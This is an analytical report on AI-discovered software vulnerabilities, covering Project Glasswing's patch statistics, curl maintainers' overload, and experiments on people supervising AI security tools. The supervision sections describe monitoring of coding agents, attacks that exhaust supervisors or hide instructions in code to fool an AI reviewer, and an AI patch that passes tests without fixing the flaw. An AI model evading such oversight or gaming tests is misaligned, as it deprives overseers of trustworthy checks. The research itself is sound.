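Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were rushing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this rush can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

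The NSA's case is the only one that an official tied to patching. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked. One week of failures can't show that hasty patching has made outages more common. To show that, companies would have to publish how many patches they install and how many cause a failure, before and after the surge in discoveries.

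Whether a company should skip testing a patch depends on how likely an attack is during the test. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 outage, for an average cost of $2,000. Testing takes a week and would catch the problem, while a successful attack would cost $5 million. If the chance of an attack that week is one in 1,000, waiting costs $5,000 on average, and the company should patch immediately. If the chance is one in 100,000, waiting costs $50 on average, and it should test first. These numbers are invented, but the higher-risk case resembles an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are already using, and the lower-risk case resembles most of the backlog. A company that rushes every patch repeatedly risks outages to fix flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

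Companies can also speed up testing. Palmer wants AI to shorten it, "not bypass it and increase business risk". When a patch has to wait, National Life Group blocks the specific attack at its firewall, restricts access to the system and monitors it more closely.

In Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*, Doug Britton, an executive at RunSafe Security, argues for going further and making whole classes of flaws harder to exploit. Memory-safety mistakes once accounted for about 70% of the CVE records Microsoft issued each year, so a general defence against them could make many patches less urgent. RunSafe sells this kind of protection, which Britton presents as a complement to patching. These measures allow more time for testing, but they also require skilled staff.

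## How open-source maintainers have coped with AI-found vulnerabilities

A company that falls behind on repairs can hire engineers or move them from other work, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Their code is also public, so anyone can use an AI model to search it for flaws. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's campaign to find flaws in widely used software with AI. Most of these flaws were in code that people wrote before coding agents existed, so the project provides evidence about how many reports people can handle, but almost none about the quality of AI-written code.

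### Glasswing's public record

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Mozilla used on Firefox, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of what happened to the findings. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude found, before anyone has checked it.

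The table compares Anthropic's figures for 22 May with those Anthropic published on 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 3 |

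The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear those reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Anthropic says human review still limits the whole campaign. When its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) appeared on 8 October, the company had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. In the next few weeks it added almost 9,000 candidates and roughly 400 reviews. By November, its outside firms had judged 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed (94.2%) to be valid.

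Reporting, like review, is a bottleneck. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by this route. Some of the other 4,147 repeat known problems or concern code that the maintainers are unlikely to change, since Anthropic counts both kinds as valid, but it says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still inside the 90-day window before publication. Some maintainers had probably released fixes without an advisory, and Anthropic could easily miss those fixes. Many maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle.

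The 90-day window now explains much less of the low patch rate. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so each of those reports was at least 164 days old on 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these early reports, only 39% of the flaws would be patched, and some patches must have gone to later reports. The true share could be higher because of uncounted fixes and duplicate reports, but overload among maintainers looks like a large part of the explanation. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 reports.

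Companies repairing their own code have fixed vulnerabilities faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its commercial scanner had used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a private disclosure process. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic did not give the number of customers or the severity of the flaws.

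### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, thinks the campaign has mostly failed. By his count, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 fixed flaws on 2 November, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. He also cites many duplicates and says the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the first 34 Anthropic reports he looked at. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic.

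The figures of 217 and 629 come from two different Anthropic records, a ledger and a dashboard. The dashboard's 629 flaws were patched after Anthropic reported them. The ledger lists individual findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a code calculated from the finding's details, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not altered them. The ledger shows the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

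Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The top two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two records seem to cover nearly the same flaws but differ on how many have been patched. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch to publish details, which could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September. More than 45 days later, the ledger still showed only 217 fixes.

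VulnCheck's own data suggest that the figure of 217 in Anthropic's ledger is too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE record when they release the fix. The ledger is probably out of date, which is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping but doesn't show that maintainers have stopped fixing vulnerabilities.

Garrity divides 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which also makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't be expected to fix flaws that Anthropic has never sent them. Even as a share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, fixes are low, at 12% on the dashboard and 4% in the ledger.

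Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, and it puts findings that repeat an issue already known elsewhere in other categories. Duplicates jumped from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity reads the jump as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but Anthropic's definitions suggest a different cause. His worry about waiting is still reasonable, because he found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

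In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. In November it lowered the number to 3,225, explaining that many findings were duplicates and that it had withdrawn others. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that Anthropic later stopped counting, and may have spent time on each one. The daily average of 21 reports therefore probably understates how many they had to read.

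The outside firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, so the 94.2% rate may include bugs that the maintainers already know about or don't intend to fix. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among findings in the September ledger with ratings from both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make a queue harder to manage because volunteers use them to decide what to read first.

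The low number of attacks is weak evidence about the campaign's value. Attackers have used two of the 442 flaws, including the Ghost flaw. At the 1.3% rate that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws in general, they would have used about six, so two is low but not remarkable. Anthropic is trying to get flaws fixed before attackers find them, so the number could be low because the campaign succeeded or because it found only trivial flaws.

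Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had raised similar doubts in June. He accepted that Anthropic was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denied that Mythos was better at finding them than other models. He thought there was "something fishy" about data in which almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has since published details of more findings, which outsiders can check against the maintainers' advisories. They still can't check the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. What maintainers have written about their own work helps explain the shortage of patches.

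### Curl: from invented flaws to too many real ones

Curl is part of phones, cars, televisions and much server software. *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) lists six people on its security team, including Stenberg, and none of them is paid for the role. They assess every report and also make the project's main decisions.

The number of reports has grown greatly in just over a year, according to figures in Stenberg's own posts, including *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, *The pressure* (2026) and *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

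| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| One week in April 2026 | 7, of which the team confirmed one |
| May 2026 | More than one a day |
| About a week in October 2026 | About 10 a day |

The early AI reports were mostly worthless. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one that described a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented output from a debugging tool. The curl project was then paying rewards for valid reports, which gave people a reason to send anything that looked plausible. It stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

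At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The move lasted a month, partly because GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email and gave the team no way to publish the invalid ones. Stenberg (2026) wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially" since the rewards ended, but he wasn't sure whether that or the change of website was the cause.

The number of reports soon surged again, even without rewards, and their quality was much higher. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, about 15–16% of reports were again confirmed vulnerabilities by April, and nearly all showed signs of AI help. Stenberg no longer calls them slop, and in *ignore the slop* (2026) he describes them as typically accurate but far too long.

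Better reports mean more work for the team. Maintainers can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, they have to decide whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report, and that the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. If each report took three hours of one person's time, ten reports a day would take each of the six team members five hours a day, weekends included.

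Finding flaws with AI costs far less than checking them. In an example Stenberg cites from Contrast Security, which sells security software, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, not including fixes.

Many of the reports curl receives concern behaviour that no real user would meet. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes AI models trying strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. An application that used such a combination would often fail every time, so its developers would notice at once. The team can't refuse to assign CVE numbers to minor flaws, because anyone can appeal under the CVE Program's rules and another organisation would then issue the record. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and have promised their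 customers secure releases.

Even so, curl has fixed a lot of real flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the June release fixed 18, more than any earlier release, all of medium or low severity. The maintainers then prepared 22 fixes for the October release and moved it forward because one flaw was serious. It was the first curl had rated high severity since 2023, according to Stenberg (2026).

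Mythos was responsible for little of this. Its first search of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Garrity lists five findings from that search, including three false alarms and one ordinary bug. People using other tools found far more in the following weeks. That fits Schneier's view that Mythos was not uniquely good, although curl was already one of the most heavily tested programs and the other searchers together made more attempts.

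Curl's backlog of confirmed vulnerabilities has stayed small, at thirteen in early June and again in late October, but that count doesn't measure the strain on its maintainers. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In October he described all the key maintainers as overloaded and said the project had to act "to survive".

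The team has tried several ways to reduce the load, including accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026 except from paying customers. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Nobody needed an emergency CVE record, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He acknowledged that the team did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. People could also still find flaws during the pause and save their reports for August.

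Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public. Outsiders can therefore share the work, for example by testing a proposed fix before release, though each report takes as much work as before. Attackers can also read the discussion, which gives them a little more time to exploit each flaw. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws only. He thinks people are unlikely to post a serious one publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate the severity of their findings.

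AI has increased the number of proposed code changes too. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agent wrote, and curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals.

### OpenSSL and Firefox

The AI reports sent to OpenSSL, the encryption software in which researchers found Heartbleed, have improved in a similar way. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". By October 2026, he found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when nobody had checked them first. Reports with a working attack saved the most time because an engineer could confirm the flaw immediately.

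Arapov sounds much happier than Stenberg, and money may be part of the reason. Heartbleed brought OpenSSL funding for full-time developers. Stenberg has written that he envies projects that attracted enough money to hire several engineers after a terrible bug, and that curl might be better off if it had had such a bug. The two men are also describing different things, the quality of individual reports and the number that arrive in a day.

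Firefox is a better test of what paid staff can do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws from its Mythos search in a single release in April. By 22 May, maintainers of the 281 open-source projects that Anthropic had sent reports to had patched 97 flaws in total. Mozilla had several advantages besides money. It was searching its own code, so it didn't have to negotiate with an outside reporter. It could also run the search when its engineers were ready for the results, and tell them to stop other work.

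Few open-source projects could make that choice. Curl's volunteers would have to take the time from their jobs, their families, or the features that made them want to work on curl.

### What would help maintainers?

SecurityWeek reports that in August Anthropic put $35 million in credits for its own models towards organisations that help open-source maintainers, after $4 million in direct donations. It has also formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that helps maintainers process reports. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million would pay for 20 engineers for a year, but Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects. The credits could pay for a lot of automated triage, but not for the time maintainers spend deciding what counts as a vulnerability.

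Funding new staff would take time to help. The curl team includes people who first contributed five, nine and twenty-two years ago, and a newcomer would need a long time to learn the code as well as they have. Paying existing volunteers to work on curl during office hours could help much sooner. The companies that depend on curl have shown little urgency. Stenberg had promised to keep serving paying customers during the July break, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

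A report that includes a tested patch would save maintainers some time. Stenberg found that a few of the patches Anthropic sent him were almost exactly right, but that people more often had to work through the report and write the fix themselves. The time saved is limited for curl because its team spends most of its time deciding whether a flaw matters. A short report with a working attack would probably save more time than a patch, at least for flaws that a maintainer can reproduce.

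The sender can also do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This method shifts triage work from volunteers to two large companies, but it needs the same skilled reviewers that Anthropic is short of.

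Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. This protects their time, but the flaws remain in the software, and a longer wait gives others more time to find them. Stenberg expects that someone else would have reported the flaws that Anthropic's scan found in curl if Anthropic had not. Slower reporting makes most sense for minor flaws. It conflicts with the shorter publishing deadlines that Anthropic plans for January 2027.

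Anthropic's newest remedy is a free, opt-in scanner for open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), enrolled projects receive findings directly from the company's strongest models, without human review. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. They can also pause the reports, and unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. This removes the review bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the work to maintainers.

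The amount of work this creates for maintainers depends on the quality of the findings. Anthropic had penetration testers examine 97 high- or critical-severity findings in 48 projects from an early version. They judged that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid.

Curl's results were quite different. The scanner sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November, rating one as medium and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts on all 45, which replace the partial count that VulnCheck used:

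| The curl team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, close to the rate that Anthropic's outside firms report. But only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities, below curl's average for 2026. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier. In the one case that was completely wrong, the scanner's suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about.

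The two results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic tested serious findings and curl received minor ones. Severity seems to matter more than accuracy here. If the scanner had sent only findings it rated medium or higher, curl would have received one report, which was a real vulnerability. The team would have missed four minor vulnerabilities but avoided triaging 40 findings that were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic could still have sent the 36 real bugs among those 40 as ordinary bug reports, for volunteers to fix when they had time.

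Curl was also a poor fit for the scanner, which Anthropic designed for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October, days after Stenberg had written that the team was close to its limit. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary bugs in the same email. Stenberg wrote that curl may leave the programme if future findings are this trivial.

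## Experiments on people supervising AI security tools

A supervisor is useful if they catch the tool's mistakes or have information about the company that the tool lacks. In experiments, analysts with AI help do better on average than analysts without it. But they often fail to notice when the AI is wrong, especially when it reports no threat.

### One person and 480 findings

Suppose an AI tool reports 480 flaws a day, and 24 of them (5%) don't exist. A person who spends ten minutes on each report can check 48 in an eight-hour day.

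| Choice | People needed | Wrong findings caught | Wrong findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every finding for ten minutes | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Check a random 10% | 1 | 2.4 on average | 21.6 on average |
| Check every finding for one minute | 1 | 12, if a quick look catches half | 12 |

The first two rows are based on the overly generous assumption that a ten-minute check never fails. Even then, catching each wrong finding takes 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 minutes of checking, so full checking saves labour only if an engineer would otherwise waste more than 200 minutes on the imaginary flaw. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, catching each mistake would take nearly 17 hours. Better tools therefore make full checking harder to justify, although each remaining mistake may do as much harm as before.

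A random sample catches few mistakes, but it gives a rough idea of how often the tool is wrong. With 24 wrong findings among the 480, there is about a 7% chance that a sample of 48 contains none. If the supervisor finds two in the sample, the true error rate could be from under 1% to about 14%, so the team would need several days of samples to notice that the tool had got worse.

The one-minute check catches more mistakes than the sample if it finds over 10% of them. But people in a hurry also reject correct reports. If the supervisor dismissed 5% of the 456 correct reports, the company would ignore about 23 real flaws.

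The supervisor could also check only the exceptions, such as findings that the tool marks as uncertain. If the 48 least certain findings included half of the wrong ones, one person could catch 12 mistakes a day. This works only if the tool tends to be less certain about the findings it gets wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 480 findings a day, the first would need four supervisors and the second three, so a tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many people it needs.

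### Approving every action

Some tools take action as well as report findings, for example by running commands or changing a firewall rule. The strictest way to supervise them is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code used to work this way by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

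A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall during the session. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption, and the 89% would mean less if the classifier also blocked many harmless commands. If a one-minute check of the 480 findings caught mistakes at the testers' average rate, it would miss about 21 of the 24 mistakes.

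People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. In the new default mode, the classifier approves or blocks individual actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. It also describes attacks that could exploit tired supervisors by flooding them with requests or showing them a harmless-looking summary.

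### Trials of analysts with and without AI

In 2023, Microsoft ran one of the earliest trials, which tested an assistant based on GPT-4 with 149 novices. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. GPT-4 is long out of date, and later trials have tested tools that investigate a case and reach a verdict themselves.

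The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two cloud-security alerts with or without a tool from Dropzone AI. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own agent with 167 outside analysts, who sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. About a quarter of the analysts had less than a year's experience, and a third had more than three years. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a much smaller experiment on intrusion alerts, with 13 participants judging by its percentages and test statistics.

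| Trial | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, first alert | 68% | 97% | 45% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, second alert | 63% | 85% | 61% |
| Bono, whole queue | 68% | 83% | 11% (not statistically significant) |
| *ContextBuddy*, one-time advice | 65% | 87% | 24% |

(The accuracy figures for Bono's trial are calculated from its results for each type of email.)

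The gains are large and similar across the trials, but the companies that make the tools were involved in most of this research. Dropzone supported the Cloud Security Alliance's project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content. In the *ContextBuddy* experiment, people's accuracy was the same with repeated advice during an investigation as with no advice, so more help isn't always better.

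Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) argues that AI also protects analysts from tiredness. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% without AI and by 16% with it. But accuracy fell more with AI, by 12 points compared with five without it. Two alerts are also too few to show fatigue, since the second may have been harder. A better test would last a whole shift and give people the alerts in random order.

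### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between two resulting errors, following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment outside security in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

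Bono's trial is the best evidence from security work because it included deliberate mistakes. Microsoft's agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono changed some verdicts and attached plausible but false explanations. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. One malicious email had the verdict "not malicious", and one harmless email had the verdict "malicious". One group saw the verdicts and explanations, and another worked without them. Both groups earned more for speed and accuracy.

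| The AI's verdict | Analysts correct without seeing it | Analysts correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 82% | 88% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", but wrong | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. When the AI wrongly marked a malicious email as safe, 46% of analysts missed it, compared with 17% of analysts working alone. Each person saw only one such email, so these percentages represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The analysts did not overtrust the AI in the same way when it raised an alarm.

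At these rates, analysts with the AI judged about 21 of the 25 emails in a queue correctly, compared with 17 for those without it. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails. The AI helped almost entirely by reducing false alarms, which saves work but doesn't stop more attacks.

Bono concludes that analysts should not look at emails the agent classifies as harmless, because they mostly agree with it. The trial's most striking result, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes that analysts skip these emails and that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent is 80% accurate on malicious emails and a fifth of all emails are malicious, the gain falls to about threefold.

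However, analysts who checked the all-clears caught 54% of the false ones. Without that check, they would catch about 3.5 malicious emails per queue instead of 4.1. Checking the all-clears took roughly 37 minutes per queue (the paper labels its times as seconds but must mean minutes), or nearly 70 minutes for each extra malicious email caught. In Microsoft's real mail, where only about 12% of reported emails were malicious, each extra catch would take around two hours. That could be worthwhile if the email was aimed at somebody who can authorise large payments, but not if the company's other defences would stop the attack.

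Analysts might miss more of the agent's real mistakes, which probably involve emails that are harder to judge than those in the experiment. But Bono's analysts were using the tool for the first time, and a supervisor who has used one for months may have learned where it tends to fail. Analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, perhaps because juniors spend more of their working day on such emails.

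### Supervision in a working security centre

Field studies show what supervisors do when researchers haven't planted mistakes. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report. It could look up information but not change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts in 2026.

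The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same kind of alert, caused by software that disguises where a connection leads. The analysts knew that students often run such software, though it might be alarming on a company network.

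The analysts also caught some plain errors. In one case the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst found this out only by asking where it had come from.

Nearly all of the analysts' changes made a verdict less serious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the AI's verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody outside the team rechecked them, and Bono's analysts trusted this kind of verdict too much. Banstola and colleagues say their observations ease the worry about excessive trust. The observations show that analysts questioned the AI's alarms, but they are much weaker evidence about how analysts treated alerts it had judged harmless. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that over-reliance is a central concern among people who work in such centres.

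The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes to close an alert, so ten minutes per finding is realistic for this kind of work. They thought the assistant saved them 30–50% of their time, but the centre had no records of how long they took without it, and they chose which alerts to give it. One analyst used the time saved to investigate in more depth, which would improve the work without reducing the number of analysts needed.

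### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers say they are stricter with code from an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. If some doubt remained about a change, 19% said they would block it from a human and 44% said they would block it from an AI.

There is less experimental evidence that this caution helps reviewers find more flaws. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at the code labelled as AI-generated for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but did not read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the reviewers found.

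*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured reviewers' mistakes in an experiment with 385 participants. Reviewers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, and labeling the code as written by a human or an AI made no clear difference. This is worrying because security flaws are also easiest to miss in complex code.

Labels saying who wrote the code can distract people from the code itself. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose between two security patches. They then told the participants that a human had written one and an AI the other. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, although AI had written both.

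No published trial appears to have measured how often reviewers find security flaws in changes written by a modern coding agent, or how that rate falls over a day of reviewing. At the software company whose output doubled, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but nobody counted the flaws they missed. Reading the agent's own account of its work may not help reviewers much. In user studies outside security, people who read an agent's long record of its actions missed small but important errors (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

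### Can training fix the problem?

The most encouraging result predates coding agents. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed code containing vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. If "eight times" is meant literally, fewer than one in eight reviewers found the flaw without being asked to focus on security. Many of the others must already have had the knowledge they needed but weren't looking for security problems. However, the experiment was a single session, and the instruction may lose its effect after many reviews.

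Nobody seems to have published a trial in which supervisors of AI security tools were trained and then tested on planted errors. Bono's analysts were told that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and they still missed nearly half of the wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. Regular practice with planted errors might work better, because supervisors would find out what they had missed.

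Changing how people work with the tool may be easier than changing the people. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its answer, though this loses much of the time the AI saves. It also cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance unless checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by attaching screenshots of the original evidence, which the language model could not have invented. Use of the assistant then rose from almost nothing to nearly half of all alerts in the last four weeks, although this doesn't show that the analysts caught more errors.

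### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI doesn't get tired, and it costs very little. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort. Even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong changes. (Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers like these in its own software.)

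These were ordinary faults, not security flaws, and the models were instructed not to reject a change over security remarks. The stricter standard is also debatable because, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how well AI would check security work.

Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, a second AI checking the 480 findings would reject about ten of the 24 wrong ones and 39 of the correct ones. One person could recheck almost all of these 49 in a day. The AI reviews would cost about $20, and the person would find up to ten mistakes, compared with two or three if they checked a random sample instead.

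About 14 wrong findings would still get through. These may be the hardest for any AI to recognise, because models trained in similar ways can share weaknesses. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code that mislead both the tool and the second AI. The 431 findings that the second AI accepted would include the mistakes both AIs missed, so the supervisor should spend part of the day checking a random sample of them.

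## Tests of AI-written patches

A shortage of security staff would matter much less if AI could repair flaws as fast as it finds or creates them. In the earlier example, five engineers who need five hours per fix can make 100 fixes a month. If AI did most of the work and each fix took an engineer one hour, they could make 500, far more than the 160 findings a month they would face after coding agents doubled the company's output. Whether this is realistic depends on how often AI-written patches are correct and how long a person needs to check them.

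### How a repair system works

A typical system for programs in C or C++ goes through these steps:

1. It runs the attack on a fresh copy of the program, built with a sanitizer, a tool that halts the program when it misuses memory and reports where this happened.
2. A model reads the report, searches the code and decides what caused the flaw.
3. The model edits the code.
4. The system compiles the program, repeats the attack and runs the project's existing tests. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
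5. A person reviews the patch.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a system that ranks functions by relevance, shows the model the top 20 and gives the model up to 150 turns. The run ends as soon as a patch compiles, stops the attack and passes the project's tests. The patch has therefore been checked only against one attack and the behaviour those tests cover.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

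A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can stop an attack without repairing the flaw. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine runs. If a command has 15 or more arguments (the values it works on), the compiler must pack them into one list. In one situation, it checked against the wrong number and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as the list and read memory it should not have touched.

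The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent instead added a check at the point in the virtual machine where the program had crashed, to confirm that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported attack, but the compiler still made the same mistake. A similar command still crashed, and if the first argument happened to be a list, the program treated it as the whole set of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer.

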